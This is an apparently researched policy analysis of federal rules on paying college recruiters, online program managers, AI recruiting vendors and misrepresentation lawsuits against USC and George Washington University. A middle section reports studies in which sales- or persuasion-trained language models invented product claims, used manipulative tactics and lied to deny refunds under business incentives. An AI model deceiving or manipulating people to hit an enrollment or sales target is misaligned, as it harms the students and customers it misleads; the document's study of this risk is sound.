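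The department's reasoning depends mainly on the college's control over enrollment. A recruiter who also decides how many students to enroll has essentially no limit and earns money from each additional student. The department argued that a payment based on tuition does not encourage recruiting in the same way if the college sets the number and hires an unaffiliated company for a bundle of services.

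The argument has some force when the college sets a firm limit on enrollment. Suppose a college admits 200 students a year to a $50,000 degree and pays an OPM 50 percent of tuition. The company gains nothing by recruiting more than 200 students, but if only 150 have enrolled, filling the other 50 places would bring it up to $1.25 million. Until the program is full, the company has the same reason to recruit as it would without a cap.

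Student Defense's *The Bundled Services Loophole* makes this objection and adds that online programs can expand more easily than classes on a campus. It also argues that a college's control over enrollment doesn't distinguish an OPM from a company that only recruits, since the college could cap enrollment in either case. That is a serious problem for the department's reasoning, because it means that bundling services does little to justify the exception. Student Defense also claims that an OPM stands to gain more than a pure recruiter because it charges for more work, but this is less certain, since the OPM also has to pay for that work.

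PNPI notes that, in practice, contracts obtained by the Century Foundation gave some OPMs control over curriculum decisions, admissions standards and more. The conditions, especially the ban on commissions for individual recruiters, can still help if colleges enforce them, but they leave the company's own financial interest largely in place.

### The legal dispute

Student Defense and the Century Foundation both want the exception repealed. The legal case against it begins with the statute, which bans payments based "directly or indirectly" on enrollment and applies to "entities" as well as people. Congress wrote one exception into the law, for foreign students, and its conference report, in which House and Senate negotiators explained the final bill, allowed salaries based on merit. Student Defense cites *United States v. Johnson* (2000), in which the Supreme Court ruled that when Congress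 provides exceptions in a statute, courts do not necessarily have authority to create others.

The department's statements support the critics. In 2010 it said that removing the safe harbors would bring the rules closer to the statute. Five months after finalizing the removal, it again allowed colleges to share tuition with recruiting companies, without a public comment period. Third Way's *Comments to the Department of Education on the Incentive Compensation Prohibition* blames heavy lobbying by the young OPM industry. Student Defense overstates when it calls the college's control of enrollment the only difference between the letter and the old safe harbor, since the letter also requires that the company be unaffiliated and forbids separate payment for recruiting. But none of these conditions is in the statute.

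2U and edX read the same words differently, arguing that Congress banned payment for success in enrolling individual students and was worried about salespeople with the power to close a sale. In their view, a share of tuition pays for a bundle of services, and an independent company that does not decide admissions is not such a salesperson.

Other defenders rely on the word "solely." The 1992 conference report described the ban as targeting payments based solely on success in recruiting, enrollment or aid awards. Gibson Dunn cites a 2008 decision, *United States ex rel. Bott v. Silicon Valley Colleges*, in which the federal appeals court for the western states read the ban the same way. If that reading is right, a payment that also covers teaching support and technology might be lawful. However, Congress did not put "solely" in the statute, and the word "indirectly" suggests a broader ban.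 The conference report was also explaining why colleges could still give ordinary merit raises, which does not amount to approving payment of a share of tuition to a company.

2U and edX's argument from history is stronger. In 2002 the department allowed tuition sharing for bundled services, and in 2008 Congress revised the Title IV conditions without changing the ban. Courts sometimes take this as a sign that Congress approves of an agency's interpretation. The companies add that the department's position has lasted through five presidential administrations. But in 2010 the department removed the safe harbor that was the clearest statement of that position, which weakens the argument.

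Both sides cite the same page of the 2010 rules. Commenters had asked whether tuition-sharing arrangements that included recruiting would remain lawful. According to Student Defense, the department answered only that such arrangements must comply with the new regulation. 2U and edX emphasize that it also promised examples of permitted arrangements with third parties. The promise shows that the department expected some contracts with outside companies to be lawful, but not that it had already decided to allow tuition sharing for recruiting.

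On the text alone, the critics have the better argument. The department itself regards payment based on tuition as indirect payment for recruiting, and the letter's conditions do not change that. A court might still hesitate to overturn an arrangement that hundreds of colleges have relied on for more than a decade.

### The 2023 review and the end of Chevron deference

In February 2023 the department invited comments on the exception, and in March it held public listening sessions. It asked how the exception affected tuition, enrollment and student outcomes, what would happen if colleges moved to fee-for-service, and how much of the money went to recruiting.

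2U answered that recruitment and related expenses took about 9 percent of its revenue in 2022, while Hall estimated that marketing and sales took 54 percent from 2016 to 2020. The years differ, but much of the gap probably comes from what each figure counts, since most of the cost of finding students can go to marketing rather than recruitment. 2U wanted the department to keep the 2011 distinction between recruiting individuals and marketing to the public. It also suggested that colleges disclose their contractors and give the department copies of the contracts.

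In June 2024, while the review was under way, the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Under that doctrine, courts had for 40 years accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

The ruling probably makes little difference to the 2011 letter. Student Defense had argued in 2023 that *Chevron* would not protect the letter anyway, because the department had issued it without public notice and comment. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), which courts still follow, a court would have given the letter only as much weight as its reasoning deserved. Judges consider how thorough an agency's reasoning is and whether the agency has been consistent. The letter does poorly on both, because its explanation is short and it came soon after the department removed a similar safe harbor.

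The end of Chevron has a larger effect on what the department can do next. Before 2024 it could have put either the exception or a ban on tuition shares into a formal regulation and asked courts to defer to it. A court would now compare either rule with the statute itself. The 2010 regulation is more secure because the appeals court upheld most of it in 2012, and the Supreme Court said in *Loper Bright* that it was not calling into question earlier decisions based on Chevron.

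Following the 2011 letter does not fully protect a college from a lawsuit. Under the False Claims Act, the government, or a whistleblower on its behalf, can sue to recover federal money obtained through false claims. A judge could decide that the exception conflicts with the statute. But the plaintiff would still have to show that the college knew its claims were false or recklessly ignored that possibility, which would be difficult if the college had followed the department's published conditions.

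### The position in late 2026

By November 2024, colleges expected the Education Department to change or withdraw the 2011 letter before the Trump administration took office. Foxx (2024), the Republican who chaired the House education committee, urged the department not to act without Congress. Her letter quoted Morehouse College as saying that a tuition-sharing contract had let it open an online program in half a year, enroll more than 550 students and charge half the campus price per credit. The American Council on Education (2024), which represents colleges, asked the department to let existing contracts run their full terms if it withdrew the guidance.

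The department kept the exception. On January 14, 2025, in a letter mainly about false statements by contractors, it restated that a company may receive a share of tuition for recruiting if it provides a bundle of services and the college independently controls admission and enrollment. Cheryl Dowd wrote in a policy tracker for colleges that this reaffirmed that such contracts are permissible.

Congress could settle the question by writing the exception into the statute or expressly banning it. Foxx asked the department to work with Congress to clarify the law. In April 2025, Representative Mark Takano, a Democrat, introduced a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) with sections on incentive compensation and federal oversight of contractors. Neither effort had replaced the 2011 letter by July 2026, when the inspector general's office still cited it to auditors as guidance on the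 ban.

Under federal guidance, colleges may still pay an OPM a share of tuition unless state law forbids it, as Minnesota's does in some cases. The department could withdraw that permission with another letter. The inspector general has told auditors to look beyond the wording of contracts. For example, the firm that recruited for British universities sometimes proposed annual "flat fees" equal to the commissions it would otherwise have earned.

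## Does the commission ban reach a vendor whose software recruits students or sets their aid?

The incentive compensation ban covers an AI vendor whose software recruits students, if the vendor's pay depends on enrollment. It probably doesn't cover a vendor that only recommends scholarship amounts, though the law is less clear there. No court or federal official appears to have addressed either case. The ban restricts only how a college pays a vendor, so the vendor can still tune its software to enroll as many students as possible.

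### How AI vendors charge colleges

Most of the prices that are public are license fees. In September 2024 the College of Charleston, a public institution in South Carolina, bought an AI recruiter from CollegeVine without competitive bidding, for an estimated $750,000 over five years. Its *Justification for Award Without Competition* describes software that contacts students by phone, text, email and mail, "nurturing them towards enrollment." The college expected to get more applications and expected a larger share of admitted students to enroll. The form does not tie any of the price to those results.

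Other license prices depend on a college's size. Element451, which sells AI-based student recruiting and support software, sets an annual price by institution size and level of support. Technolutions' *Licensing for the Entire Student Lifecycle* prices admissions software by the number of applications a college receives, from $30,000 a year for fewer than 1,500 to $175,000 for 80,000 to 100,000. The price rises mainly because a college with more applications uses the software more. This pricing would look more like a commission if the software were finding the applicants.

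Some vendors charge for each student who responds. Kollegio runs an AI college-search tool for students and sends them messages on behalf of colleges that want to recruit them. According to Kollegio's *Higher Ed Marketing Services*, colleges pay no retainer or platform fee, only a charge for each student who engages with a message.

Information on what colleges pay for AI phone calls is harder to find. APUS, for example, does not publish what it pays the vendors in its pilots. Salesforce at first priced its Agentforce agents by the conversation, according to Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing*. Salesforce reports that one customer, Unity Environmental University, is using the agents in recruiting as it tries to grow from 10,000 students to 50,000 by 2030.

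No AI vendor appears to advertise charging per enrolled student or taking a share of a college's added revenue. Many vendors negotiate prices privately, so such contracts may still exist. Online program managers (OPMs) could also introduce them. AllCampus' *Pricing Models* lists a tuition share, fee-for-service, and a hybrid of an agency fee and incentive pay as options for colleges.

### The move toward paying for results

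Outside higher education, more AI companies are charging only when their software succeeds. OpenAI now lets some major customers pay only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a customer support request, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. Salesforce, Oracle and HubSpot have introduced or pitched similar plans. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that 23 percent of companies in a 2026 survey of AI product builders used outcome-based pricing, up from 18 percent six months earlier.

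This pricing appeals to buyers because the vendor bears the risk that the software fails. Intercom, a customer service company, charged 99 cents for each problem its Fin agent resolved, though it expected to spend $1.21 on each one. Activant Capital, an investment firm, argues that per-minute pricing instead rewards vendors of voice agents for long calls.

The definition of success matters a great deal. CX Foundation (2026) lists what several vendors count as a resolved problem:

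| Product | What counts as resolved | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Help Agent | The customer says the case was resolved | $2.00 |
| Zendesk AI Agents | The customer does not make contact again within 72 hours | $1.50 |
| Fin | The customer confirms satisfaction, or leaves without asking for a human within 24 hours | $0.99 |

Under the second and third definitions, a customer who gives up in frustration can count as a success.

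Some sales software is already priced by outcome. Since April 2026, HubSpot has charged $1.00 for each qualified lead that its AI recommends contacting. If a college bought recruiting services this way, the easiest outcomes to count would be replies, appointments, applications and enrollments, and the federal ban forbids or restricts each of these as a basis for payment.

### Which vendors the ban covers

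The ban applies to "persons or entities" that recruit or admit students or decide on aid. A software vendor is an entity that the college pays, although the software itself is neither a person nor an entity. Thompson Coburn's *Third‑Party Recruiters and the Incentive Compensation Ban* (2026) tells colleges to consider the ban when they hire enrollment-management vendors, marketing partners, call centers and lead generators.

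A vendor could reply that it only supplies a tool and that the college does the recruiting, as it would with a telephone system. This argument is reasonable for a database but weak for an agent that decides whom to contact and what to say. CollegeVine's own sales material also undercuts it. *Beyond chatbots*, a presentation by company executives Bhaskara and Smith, describes AI that works as a team member and adds capacity for one-to-one recruiting.

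There seems to be no official statement or published legal commentary on how the ban applies to AI recruiters. The U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General's *Incentive Compensation Ban and the Study Across the Pond Case* (2026), an alert to auditors about a firm that recruited for British universities, does not mention AI, and neither does Thompson Coburn's discussion of the case. The analysis of the four contracts below, whose prices are invented, is therefore partly inference.

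### Four contracts

Suppose a vendor charges $3 per completed call for a voice agent that phones prospective students. The vendor is an entity and calling prospective students individually is recruiting, so the ban applies if the $3 is a payment for success in securing enrollments. If a completed call means any conversation that reaches its end, the vendor earns the same whether or not the student is interested, so the contract is probably lawful. The regulation does count any contact with a prospective student as part of securing enrollments, but the $3 is payment for making calls, much like an hourly wage for a human caller.

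The answer changes if "completed" means the student booked an appointment with admissions, because the ban prohibits paying recruiters per appointment. It probably also prohibits paying for each call transferred to an admissions office, although the rule does not mention transfers.

Kollegio's pricing is closer to violating the ban than a flat price per call. Kollegio could argue that it only sells contact information, which colleges may buy. However, it charges only for students who respond to a message promoting the college, and that response is arguably the kind of later action that the ban does not allow the price to depend on. No official appears to have ruled on such an arrangement.

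A contract that pays a vendor $400 per enrolled student for its AI recruiting agent breaks the ban unless the bundled services exception applies. The vendor is an entity that recruits, and its pay depends on how many students enroll. Nothing in the statute suggests that using software to make the calls changes this.

The exception requires a bundle of services, so it does not cover a vendor that only recruits. Even if the vendor added student support software and a chatbot for current students, the college still could not pay separately for recruiting. According to the inspector general's alert, the firm in the British case priced recruiting by one measure and its other services by another, and billed for them separately. An AI vendor that charged $400 per enrolled student for its recruiting agent and a monthly fee for everything else would have the same problem.

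A single price for the whole bundle might qualify if the college controlled admissions and the vendor met the other conditions. Thompson Coburn adds that recruiting must not be the main service. The 2011 letter sets no such limit, but a cautious vendor would follow it.

The AI vendor may also work for another contractor. Human Capital Education, for example, has agreed to use CollegeVine's AI platform in the enrollment services it runs for online programs. Suppose a company in that position received a lawful share of tuition from a college and paid its AI supplier for each enrolled student. The 2011 letter forbids the company from making such payments "to its employees," and a software supplier is not an employee. The statute's ban on paying "indirectly" for enrollments might still cover the payment, but this is untested.

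An AI-search agency might charge a college $8,000 a month to make AI assistants recommend it, plus a $25,000 bonus if applications grow by 10 percent. The monthly fee is lawful because it does not depend on enrollment, but the bonus is lawful only if the agency's work is marketing and not recruiting.

An agency that rewrites public web pages never contacts a student, so its work counts as marketing rather than recruiting under the 2011 letter. An AI assistant may use those pages to answer a student's question with advice fitted to their grades and budget, but the agency does not write or send that answer, so its work probably still counts as marketing. If the agency also ran a chatbot that followed up with interested students, it would be recruiting and the bonus would be unlawful.

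Auditors may be uneasy about the bonus in either case. Ritter (2026), of the audit firm Maher Duessel, warns in *Incentive Compensation: A Compliance Reminder For Community Colleges* that marketing firms may also create a risk when their pay depends on applications or enrollments. Replacing the bonus with a flat fee may not help if the college bases the fee on the same results.

Whether the ban applies is least certain when a college pays an aid-optimization vendor 10 percent of added net tuition. Suppose a college has 2,000 students who pay an average of $20,000 each after scholarships, for a total of $40 million. The vendor's model recommends new scholarship offers, net tuition rises to $42 million, and the vendor receives $200,000.

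The college could reach $42 million by enrolling 100 more students or by charging the same 2,000 students $1,000 more each. In the first case, the vendor's fee indirectly rewards enrollment, which is how the department generally treats payments based on tuition. In the second case, it rewards smaller scholarships. The contract doesn't distinguish between the two, and the regulation bans incentive payments that depend "in any part" on enrollment, so the form of the payment raises a problem.

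It is less clear whether the ban covers the vendor's work. The statute refers to "decisions regarding the award of student financial assistance," which could include a college's own scholarships. The department's regulation refers only to federal aid. The regulation probably doesn't cover a vendor that recommends college scholarships and leaves the final decision to the aid office. It would cover a vendor whose software decided federal aid awards.

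The ban covers entities that do any recruiting, so a vendor that models aid may be covered because of its other services. A CollegeVine presentation describes AI for one-to-one recruiting and also promotes modeling to maximize "NTR," or net tuition revenue. If one company both recruited for a college and modeled its aid, it would need the bundled services exception to charge a fee based on net tuition. That exception requires the college to decide how many students enroll, which is harder to show when the vendor's software recommends the prices that affect whether students enroll.

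| Contract | Does the vendor do covered work? | Does its pay depend on enrollment? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice agent, per completed call | Yes | Not if every finished call counts | Probably lawful (inference); banned if only booked appointments count (settled) |
| Recruiting agent, per enrolled student | Yes | Yes | Banned without a bundle (follows from the text); possibly lawful with one (inference) |
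| AI-search agency, bonus for applications | Probably not | Yes, for the bonus | Retainer lawful (settled); bonus probably lawful (inference) |
| Aid optimization, share of added net tuition | Probably not, if it only recommends college scholarships | Partly | Unsettled; banned without a bundle if the vendor also recruits (inference) |

A safer way for an AI vendor to be paid for results is presumably to charge per graduate, because colleges are allowed to reward recruiters when students graduate. The vendor would have to wait years for its money, which may be why this pricing has not caught on.

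### How an optimization target can replace a commission

The bundled services exception bars a company from paying its own recruiters commissions. This condition is supposed to keep the company's financial interest from influencing how recruiters treat students. A recruiter on a fixed salary has less reason to pressure a hesitant student.

An AI recruiting agent meets this condition automatically because it isn't paid. But a vendor can still optimize it for enrollments. Suppose a vendor tries two opening scripts on 10,000 calls each, and the first leads to 200 enrollments and the second to 230. The vendor keeps the second and tests it against a third. After many rounds, the agent becomes good at enrolling people, even if nobody has told it how to persuade them.

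The second script may have done better because it explained the program clearly, or because it implied that a scholarship was about to expire. The enrollment count is the same either way. Former HotChalk recruiters alleged that managers told them to give students false deadlines like that. With software, repeated testing could produce the same tactic without a manager asking for it, and the agent would then use it on every call.

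This can happen under a flat license too. The form the College of Charleston published does not tie payment to enrollment, so its contract appears to comply with the ban. But the ban does not address what CollegeVine tunes its agent to increase. Another vendor, Mongoose, sells "Outcome Agents" that work directly with students to drive enrollment and other results. These descriptions do not show whether either company uses enrollment data to tune its software. Some vendors may only write instructions for an existing model, which creates less of this pressure.

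### What happens when researchers tune models to sell

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), from Stanford University, is the best-known test of this concern. El and Zou asked two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon. They instructed the models to encourage customers to buy while "staying true to the provided description." Each model wrote two pitches per product, and 20 simulated customers, played by another AI model, chose between the two pitches.

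The researchers then trained the models on the winning pitches. In one version, the models also learned to predict the customers' reasons. A separate AI model checked the pitches for 1,024 new products and flagged any that could mislead buyers. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material.

The paper's headline pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. When Llama learned only from winning pitches, its win rate against the untrained model was 6.3 points above an even split, and misleading pitches rose by 5.7 percent. When it also learned from customers' reasons, its win rate was 5.9 points above even, and misleading pitches rose by 14 percent.

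The 14 percent rise in misleading pitches was small in absolute terms, from 2.28 to 2.60 percent, or about three more in 1,024. The whole increase came from one of three rounds of checking. The other two gave identical rates before and after training. Qwen's misleading pitches rose by 40 to 57 percent from an even lower base, but its sales barely improved, so the misleading pitches brought little benefit.

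A second experiment produced stronger evidence. El and Zou described the simulated customers by age, sex, education, income and location instead of by personal biography. The share of Llama's pitches that were misleading rose from 2.44 to 3.58 percent, and the increase appeared in all three rounds. The trained model was also more persuasive to real people, who preferred its pitch in 520 of 925 choices. But they were choosing between short descriptions of electronics. A degree costs far more, and a recruiting agent can respond to a student's doubts over several conversations.

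In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) studied conversations and found a much larger effect. Their models played a prosecutor in historical London criminal trials and had three turns to persuade an AI juror to convict. The researchers rewarded the models for how far the juror's opinion moved. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, so they could identify claims that a model had invented.

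After 100 training steps, the models had become much more persuasive and used over 25 percent more manipulative or deceptive strategies. With a hard-to-convince juror, invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. This behavior carried over to tasks the models had not trained on, including one in which a seller persuades a buyer to attend a house showing. That task is closer to recruiting than a murder trial is, though the buyer was still simulated and the models were again small.

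Other results suggest that a commercial incentive does not make every model deceptive. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer service agents. The researchers checked that a model knew what a customer was owed, such as a refund, then gave it a business reason to deny the claim without telling it to lie. GPT-5.5 never lied, Claude Opus 4.8 lied at most 1.6 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of the cases.

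Training for the company's benefit did not clearly increase lying in that study, although the researchers trained only a few models on a modest amount of data. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found no detectable rise in misleading messages when an agent's revenue was falling in a simulated market. Its estimates were too imprecise to rule out a sizable effect in either direction. Falling revenue also differs from training, which changes the model itself.

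The experiments show that rewarding a model only for persuasion can make it less honest, though the size of the effect varies a lot with the model and the task. None of the experiments used prospective students or a commercial recruiting agent, so we cannot infer from them how often a college's AI recruiter misleads people.

### Is software easier to control than a sales floor?

Defenders of AI recruiters can argue that software is easier to supervise than people. A college can write down what the software may not say, keep a record of every call, and correct a mistake everywhere at once. A call center manager has to train each recruiter and can listen to only some of the calls. Salaried recruiters may also cut corners even without commissions, for example because they fear being fired for missing a target.

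This is a strong argument, and some of the evidence supports it. The customer service tests show that a college can choose a model that rarely lies under commercial pressure. Training for honesty reduced lying in that study. A college can also check whether an agent's calls follow the rules, as APUS does in its pilots.

Instructions alone are less dependable once a vendor starts tuning for results. El and Zou's models had instructions to stay truthful. Wei and colleagues gave their models definitions of the forbidden tactics, which reduced misconduct at first, but the effect faded as training continued. Some models identified the tactics as forbidden in their written reasoning and used them anyway.

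Changing the reward worked better. When Wei and colleagues subtracted points for each forbidden tactic, the models used 55 to 72 percent fewer of them. But the models were also less persuasive than those trained without the penalty, and false claims were harder to reduce than coercive language. A vendor that earns $400 per enrolled student would lose money by adding such a penalty. A vendor on a flat license would not lose money directly, but it may still want high enrollment figures when the college decides whether to renew.

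## What false statements did contractors make to students, and who was liable?

Students have complained mainly that OPM recruiters posed as college employees, and that colleges sold outsourced online degrees as identical to the campus version. Most of these complaints remain unproven. Federal rules hold the college responsible for a contractor's false statements. In a lawsuit over inflated rankings at the University of Southern California, a judge dismissed the claims against the OPM, 2U, and let the case against the university continue.

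### What counts as a misrepresentation

The Higher Education Act lets the Department of Education suspend or end a college's access to federal student aid if the college substantially misrepresents its programs, its charges or its graduates' job prospects. The detailed rules are in 34 CFR 668.71 to 668.74.

A misrepresentation is a false, erroneous or misleading statement to a student, a prospective student or any member of the public. The definition does not mention intent, so a recruiter who mistakenly quotes an out-of-date price has made a misrepresentation. An omission also counts if it makes a statement misleading. For example, a recruiter might truthfully tell an applicant that a degree qualifies teachers for a license in California, but not mention that the applicant's own state doesn't accept it. The department added the wording on omissions in 2016 and maintains that it had already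 read the rule this way.

A misrepresentation is substantial if the person who heard it relied on it, or could reasonably be expected to rely on it, to their detriment (text reproduced in FindLaw's *Scope and special definitions*). The department therefore does not have to find a student who was actually misled. A recruiter's mistake about the college's founding date would probably not qualify, since few students would enroll because of it, but a false promise that credits will transfer could, because the student may pay for courses and then have to repeat them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nature of educational program* (2015) lists credit transfer and accreditation among its examples.

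The rules also cover statements by any organization or person that has an agreement with the college to provide educational programs, marketing, advertising, recruiting or admissions services. That wording is broad enough to include a vendor whose AI agent calls prospective students. The rules cover more than the incentive compensation ban, which leaves out general advertising. A college that pays its contractor a flat fee is as responsible for the contractor's statements as one that shares tuition.

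The main limit on sanctions is subject matter. The U.S. Department of Education says in its published answers to colleges' questions that it will not sanction misstatements outside the three areas in the statute: programs, charges and employability.

### The three statements in the January 2025 letter

On January 14, 2025, Nasser Paydar, the assistant secretary for postsecondary education, sent colleges a letter applying these rules to OPMs and other contractors. The U.S. Department of Education had heard of "multiple instances" of misleading statements about outsourced programs, and Paydar described three that were likely to break the rules, depending on the circumstances.

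The department knew of OPM employees who presented themselves as college employees. They emailed students from addresses ending in the college's ".edu" domain, used titles such as "admissions counselor," "student success advisor" and "placement specialist," and did not make clear that they worked for the OPM. A contractor's employee can also mislead a student on the phone by not mentioning who employs them.

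The department gave two reasons this matters. Students had told it that they judge a program differently when they know they are talking to an outside company. Colleges must also give students information about certain outsourcing agreements, but a student who does not know a contractor exists will not think to ask for it. The department was less concerned about temporary staff who help financial aid offices through their busiest months. A few states have written their own disclosure rules for OPM programs.

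Some recruiters who had been recognized for their "sales" reportedly called themselves admissions counselors. An applicant may expect a counselor to say when a program is a poor fit, but a recruiter's job is to fill the program. Massachusetts treats it as unfair or deceptive for a school to call its recruiters counselors or advisors, and New York has a similar rule for schools' agents.

The title "admissions counselor" may mislead students. If the title is accurate, a company that recruits for a share of tuition may have lost the protection of the bundled services exception, because a footnote in the letter bars such companies from taking over counseling. A company paid a flat fee does not have this second problem.

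The department considers it highly likely to be misleading to call an online program "the same as" the campus version, unless the college has specific evidence for each feature it advertises. Relevant differences may include admission criteria, faculty qualifications, the name of the school on the degree, completion, job placement, earnings and licensure. For example, under the department's reading, a college that advertises "the same degree" could be in trouble if 80 percent of campus students finish but only 50 percent of online students do, even if the diplomas are identical.

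### Who pays the penalty

Under the text in force in May 2025, which CustomsMobile's *Scope and special definitions* reproduces, the department has four options after it finds a substantial misrepresentation. If the college is only provisionally approved to receive federal aid, the department can revoke its agreement or restrict its participation. The department can also reject the college's applications to participate, or start formal proceedings to fine the college or to limit, suspend or end its access to aid.

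As with the incentive compensation ban, all these penalties fall on the college. An OPM whose recruiters lied would lose money only indirectly, for example if the college ended the contract or if the contract made the company pay. Cutting off federal aid would hurt innocent students and could close the college, so a fine seems the more realistic response to a few misleading emails.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, generally has no power over nonprofit colleges, but it can sue the businesses they hire. Paydar's letter cites several FTC cases against lead generators, firms that sell schools the contact details of prospective students. In 2016, for example, the FTC alleged that Gigats had advertised "independent" education advisors who recommended only schools that had agreed to pay for leads. In 2019 it pursued Career Education Corporation, a for-profit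 school operator, over lead generators that had allegedly invented military endorsements.

State attorneys general can also sue. In 2017 California's attorney general sued Ashford University, a for-profit online college, and its parent company, Zovio, over false and misleading statements to prospective students. In 2024 an appeals court left them owing about $21.4 million, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Appellate court upholds 21 million judgment against for profit college* (2024). Because Zovio owned the college, the case does not settle how a court would treat an OPM that only had a contract with one.

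### The social work lawsuit

None of these federal penalties gives students their money back. Students seeking refunds have sued under state consumer law, and two of the most important cases arose from USC's partnership with 2U.

In May 2023, students in USC's online social work master's program filed a class action, *Luna v. University of Southern California*, in a Los Angeles state court. The Project on Predatory Student Lending, which helps represent them, summarizes the claims in *Luna v. USC*. The students allege that USC called the online degree "the same" as the campus one and charged the same price, although the instructors, coursework and advising were inferior. They also allege that USC advertised its esteemed faculty but staffed the online courses with contingent instructors hired to teach them and used outdated recorded material.

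The students also allege that 2U's recruiters used USC email addresses to pose as USC employees and used high-pressure tactics. According to the complaint, some recruiters lied about scholarships and clinical placements that online students could not get. The students say that USC aimed the program at people of color because it considered them more likely to enroll once contacted. Higher Ed Dive reports a similar allegation about veterans.

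The suit is against USC, although 2U's employees allegedly did much of the work of misleading students. In April 2024 the court rejected most of USC's requests to dismiss claims, and that September it let an amended racial discrimination claim proceed. These rulings mean only that the allegations, if true, could support a case. PPSL's page listed no later ruling as of May 2026, and no court has decided whether the allegations are true.

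The case matters beyond USC because its allegations match all three statements in the department's letter, which cites it.

### The rankings lawsuit

The other USC case, *Favell v. University of Southern California*, is about a statement that originated with the university. U.S. News & World Report ranks education schools using data that the schools supply. The selectivity of a school's doctoral programs made up 18 percent of the score, based on the acceptance rate and the average scores on two parts of the GRE, an admissions test.

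USC's Rossier School of Education had a small, selective PhD program and a much less selective Doctor of Education (EdD) program, which it began offering online with 2U after 2015. U.S. News asked for data on both, but Jones Day, the law firm USC hired to investigate, found that the school had submitted selectivity data only for the PhD. The firm dated the misreporting to at least 2013 through 2021 (Farrington, 2026, *USC Heads To Trial Over Claims It Faked Rankings*). The students believe it started earlier. Between the 2009 and 2010 rankings, the school's reported acceptance rate fell from 50.7 to 10.5 percent, and its rank rose from 38th to 22nd.

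Former students sued USC and 2U in December 2022, alleging that they had used the rank of USC's education school to sell online degrees. The students said 2U bought Google search terms and ran advertisements on social media. U.S. News began ranking online education master's programs separately in 2013 and placed USC's program 44th, which the students said the advertisements did not mention. *Holding USC and 2U, Inc., Responsible for Deceptive Enrollment Schemes*, published by Student Defense, the group representing the students, adds that the school's dean had admitted that counting the online students would make it "drop like a rock in the rankings."

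In January 2024 Judge George Wu dismissed the claims against 2U. He ruled that the students had not shown that 2U could be liable for the statements or that it controlled what USC said (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, *Final Ruling on 2U's Motion to Dismiss Case*, 2024). He gave the students 21 days to try again.

The two defendants differed in whether they had supplied the false data. *US News rating was mere opinion* (2024), a legal blog post on the ruling, explains that a magazine's ranking is normally an opinion, while false advertising law covers statements of fact. USC could not use that defense because the students accused it of knowingly supplying false data, and data can be checked. 2U had allegedly spread the ranking but had not supplied the numbers. A company can therefore earn a share of tuition from students drawn in by a false ranking and escape liability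 if the college supplied the false data. That seems fair if the company had no reason to doubt the ranking, but it is harder to defend if the company recruited for the program missing from the data and could see how selective that program was.

The case continued against USC. In 2025 the judge allowed more than 2,000 students who had started an online teaching master's or an online EdD between August 2017 and January 2022 to sue as a class. USC argued that only about a third of students considered ranking important. Wu answered in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Tentative Ruling on Plaintiffs' Motion for Class Certification* (2025) that a false statement only has to influence a reasonable student's choice, not be the main reason for it. He also accepted, for that stage of the case, an expert's opinion that it was virtually impossible to enroll without seeing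 the false ranking, because 2U and USC controlled the marketing centrally. 2U's work could therefore be used as evidence against USC, although 2U was no longer liable.

The students want USC to refund what they overpaid because of the ranking. Their expert plans to estimate the overpayment with a conjoint survey, in which people choose between hypothetical degrees with different features and prices. If people would pay $60,000 for a degree from a highly ranked school and $54,000 for the same degree from a lower-ranked one, the ranking is worth $6,000 per student, or $12 million for 2,000 students.

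USC replies that an accurate ranking would not have changed its tuition, so nobody overpaid. This is a serious argument, since universities do not reset their prices whenever a ranking changes. But a student who would otherwise have chosen a cheaper university lost money even if USC's price would have stayed the same. Student Defense's *Ninth Circuit Denies USC's Petition to Appeal Class Certification* (2025) reports that a federal appeals court declined in July 2025 to hear USC's challenge to the class. The trial against USC is due to start on December 8, 2026.

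### The George Washington lawsuit

An earlier case failed because the students waited too long. Four former students sued George Washington University in April 2016 after each paid more than $28,000 for an online program in security and safety leadership. They alleged that the university had marketed the program as "substantially identical" to the classroom version, but gave students PowerPoint slides without any lecture or video, and scanned readings with whole sentences blurred or cut off. University records showed that at least 248 students had paid tuition since 2010, with total charges of about $5.9 million.

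In its *Memorandum Opinion* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed *Bradford v. George Washington University* under a three-year time limit. The court counted from early 2012, when the students noticed the problems. Several had filed a formal complaint less than two weeks after the program began. The suit would have been just in time if the court had counted from May 2013, when the program ended for most of them. Students who complain early and then stay, hoping the college will improve, can therefore lose their right to sue.

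### Objections to the letter and its status

Colleges and OPMs could object that the department issued the letter without inviting public comment. The regulations do not mention email addresses or job titles such as "student success advisor." The department presented the letter as a reminder of existing law, and agencies may publish interpretations without a comment period, but a court does not have to accept them. Critics of OPMs make a similar complaint about the 2011 letter that allows tuition sharing, so neither side can easily use this argument against one letter while relying on the other.

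The evidence in the letter is also open to dispute. The department cited a listening session, comments from legal aid lawyers, and the *Luna* and *Bradford* complaints. The *Luna* allegations are unproven. *Bradford* is weaker support, because the court never considered whether the claims were true and the students did not sue a contractor. These weaknesses matter less while the letter is only a warning, but to penalize a college, the department would have to establish what that college's contractor had told students.

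A stronger objection is that a recruiter's employer is not a fact about a college's programs, charges or graduates' job prospects, the only subjects the rules cover. The department answers that since 2010 its rules have required accuracy about the source of a program's services. That answer is convincing for a "placement specialist," since clinical placements are part of the degree, but less so for a recruiter who deals with students only before they enroll. Even with recruiters, a college could avoid most of the risk by having contractors name their employer in every email signature and at the start of every call.

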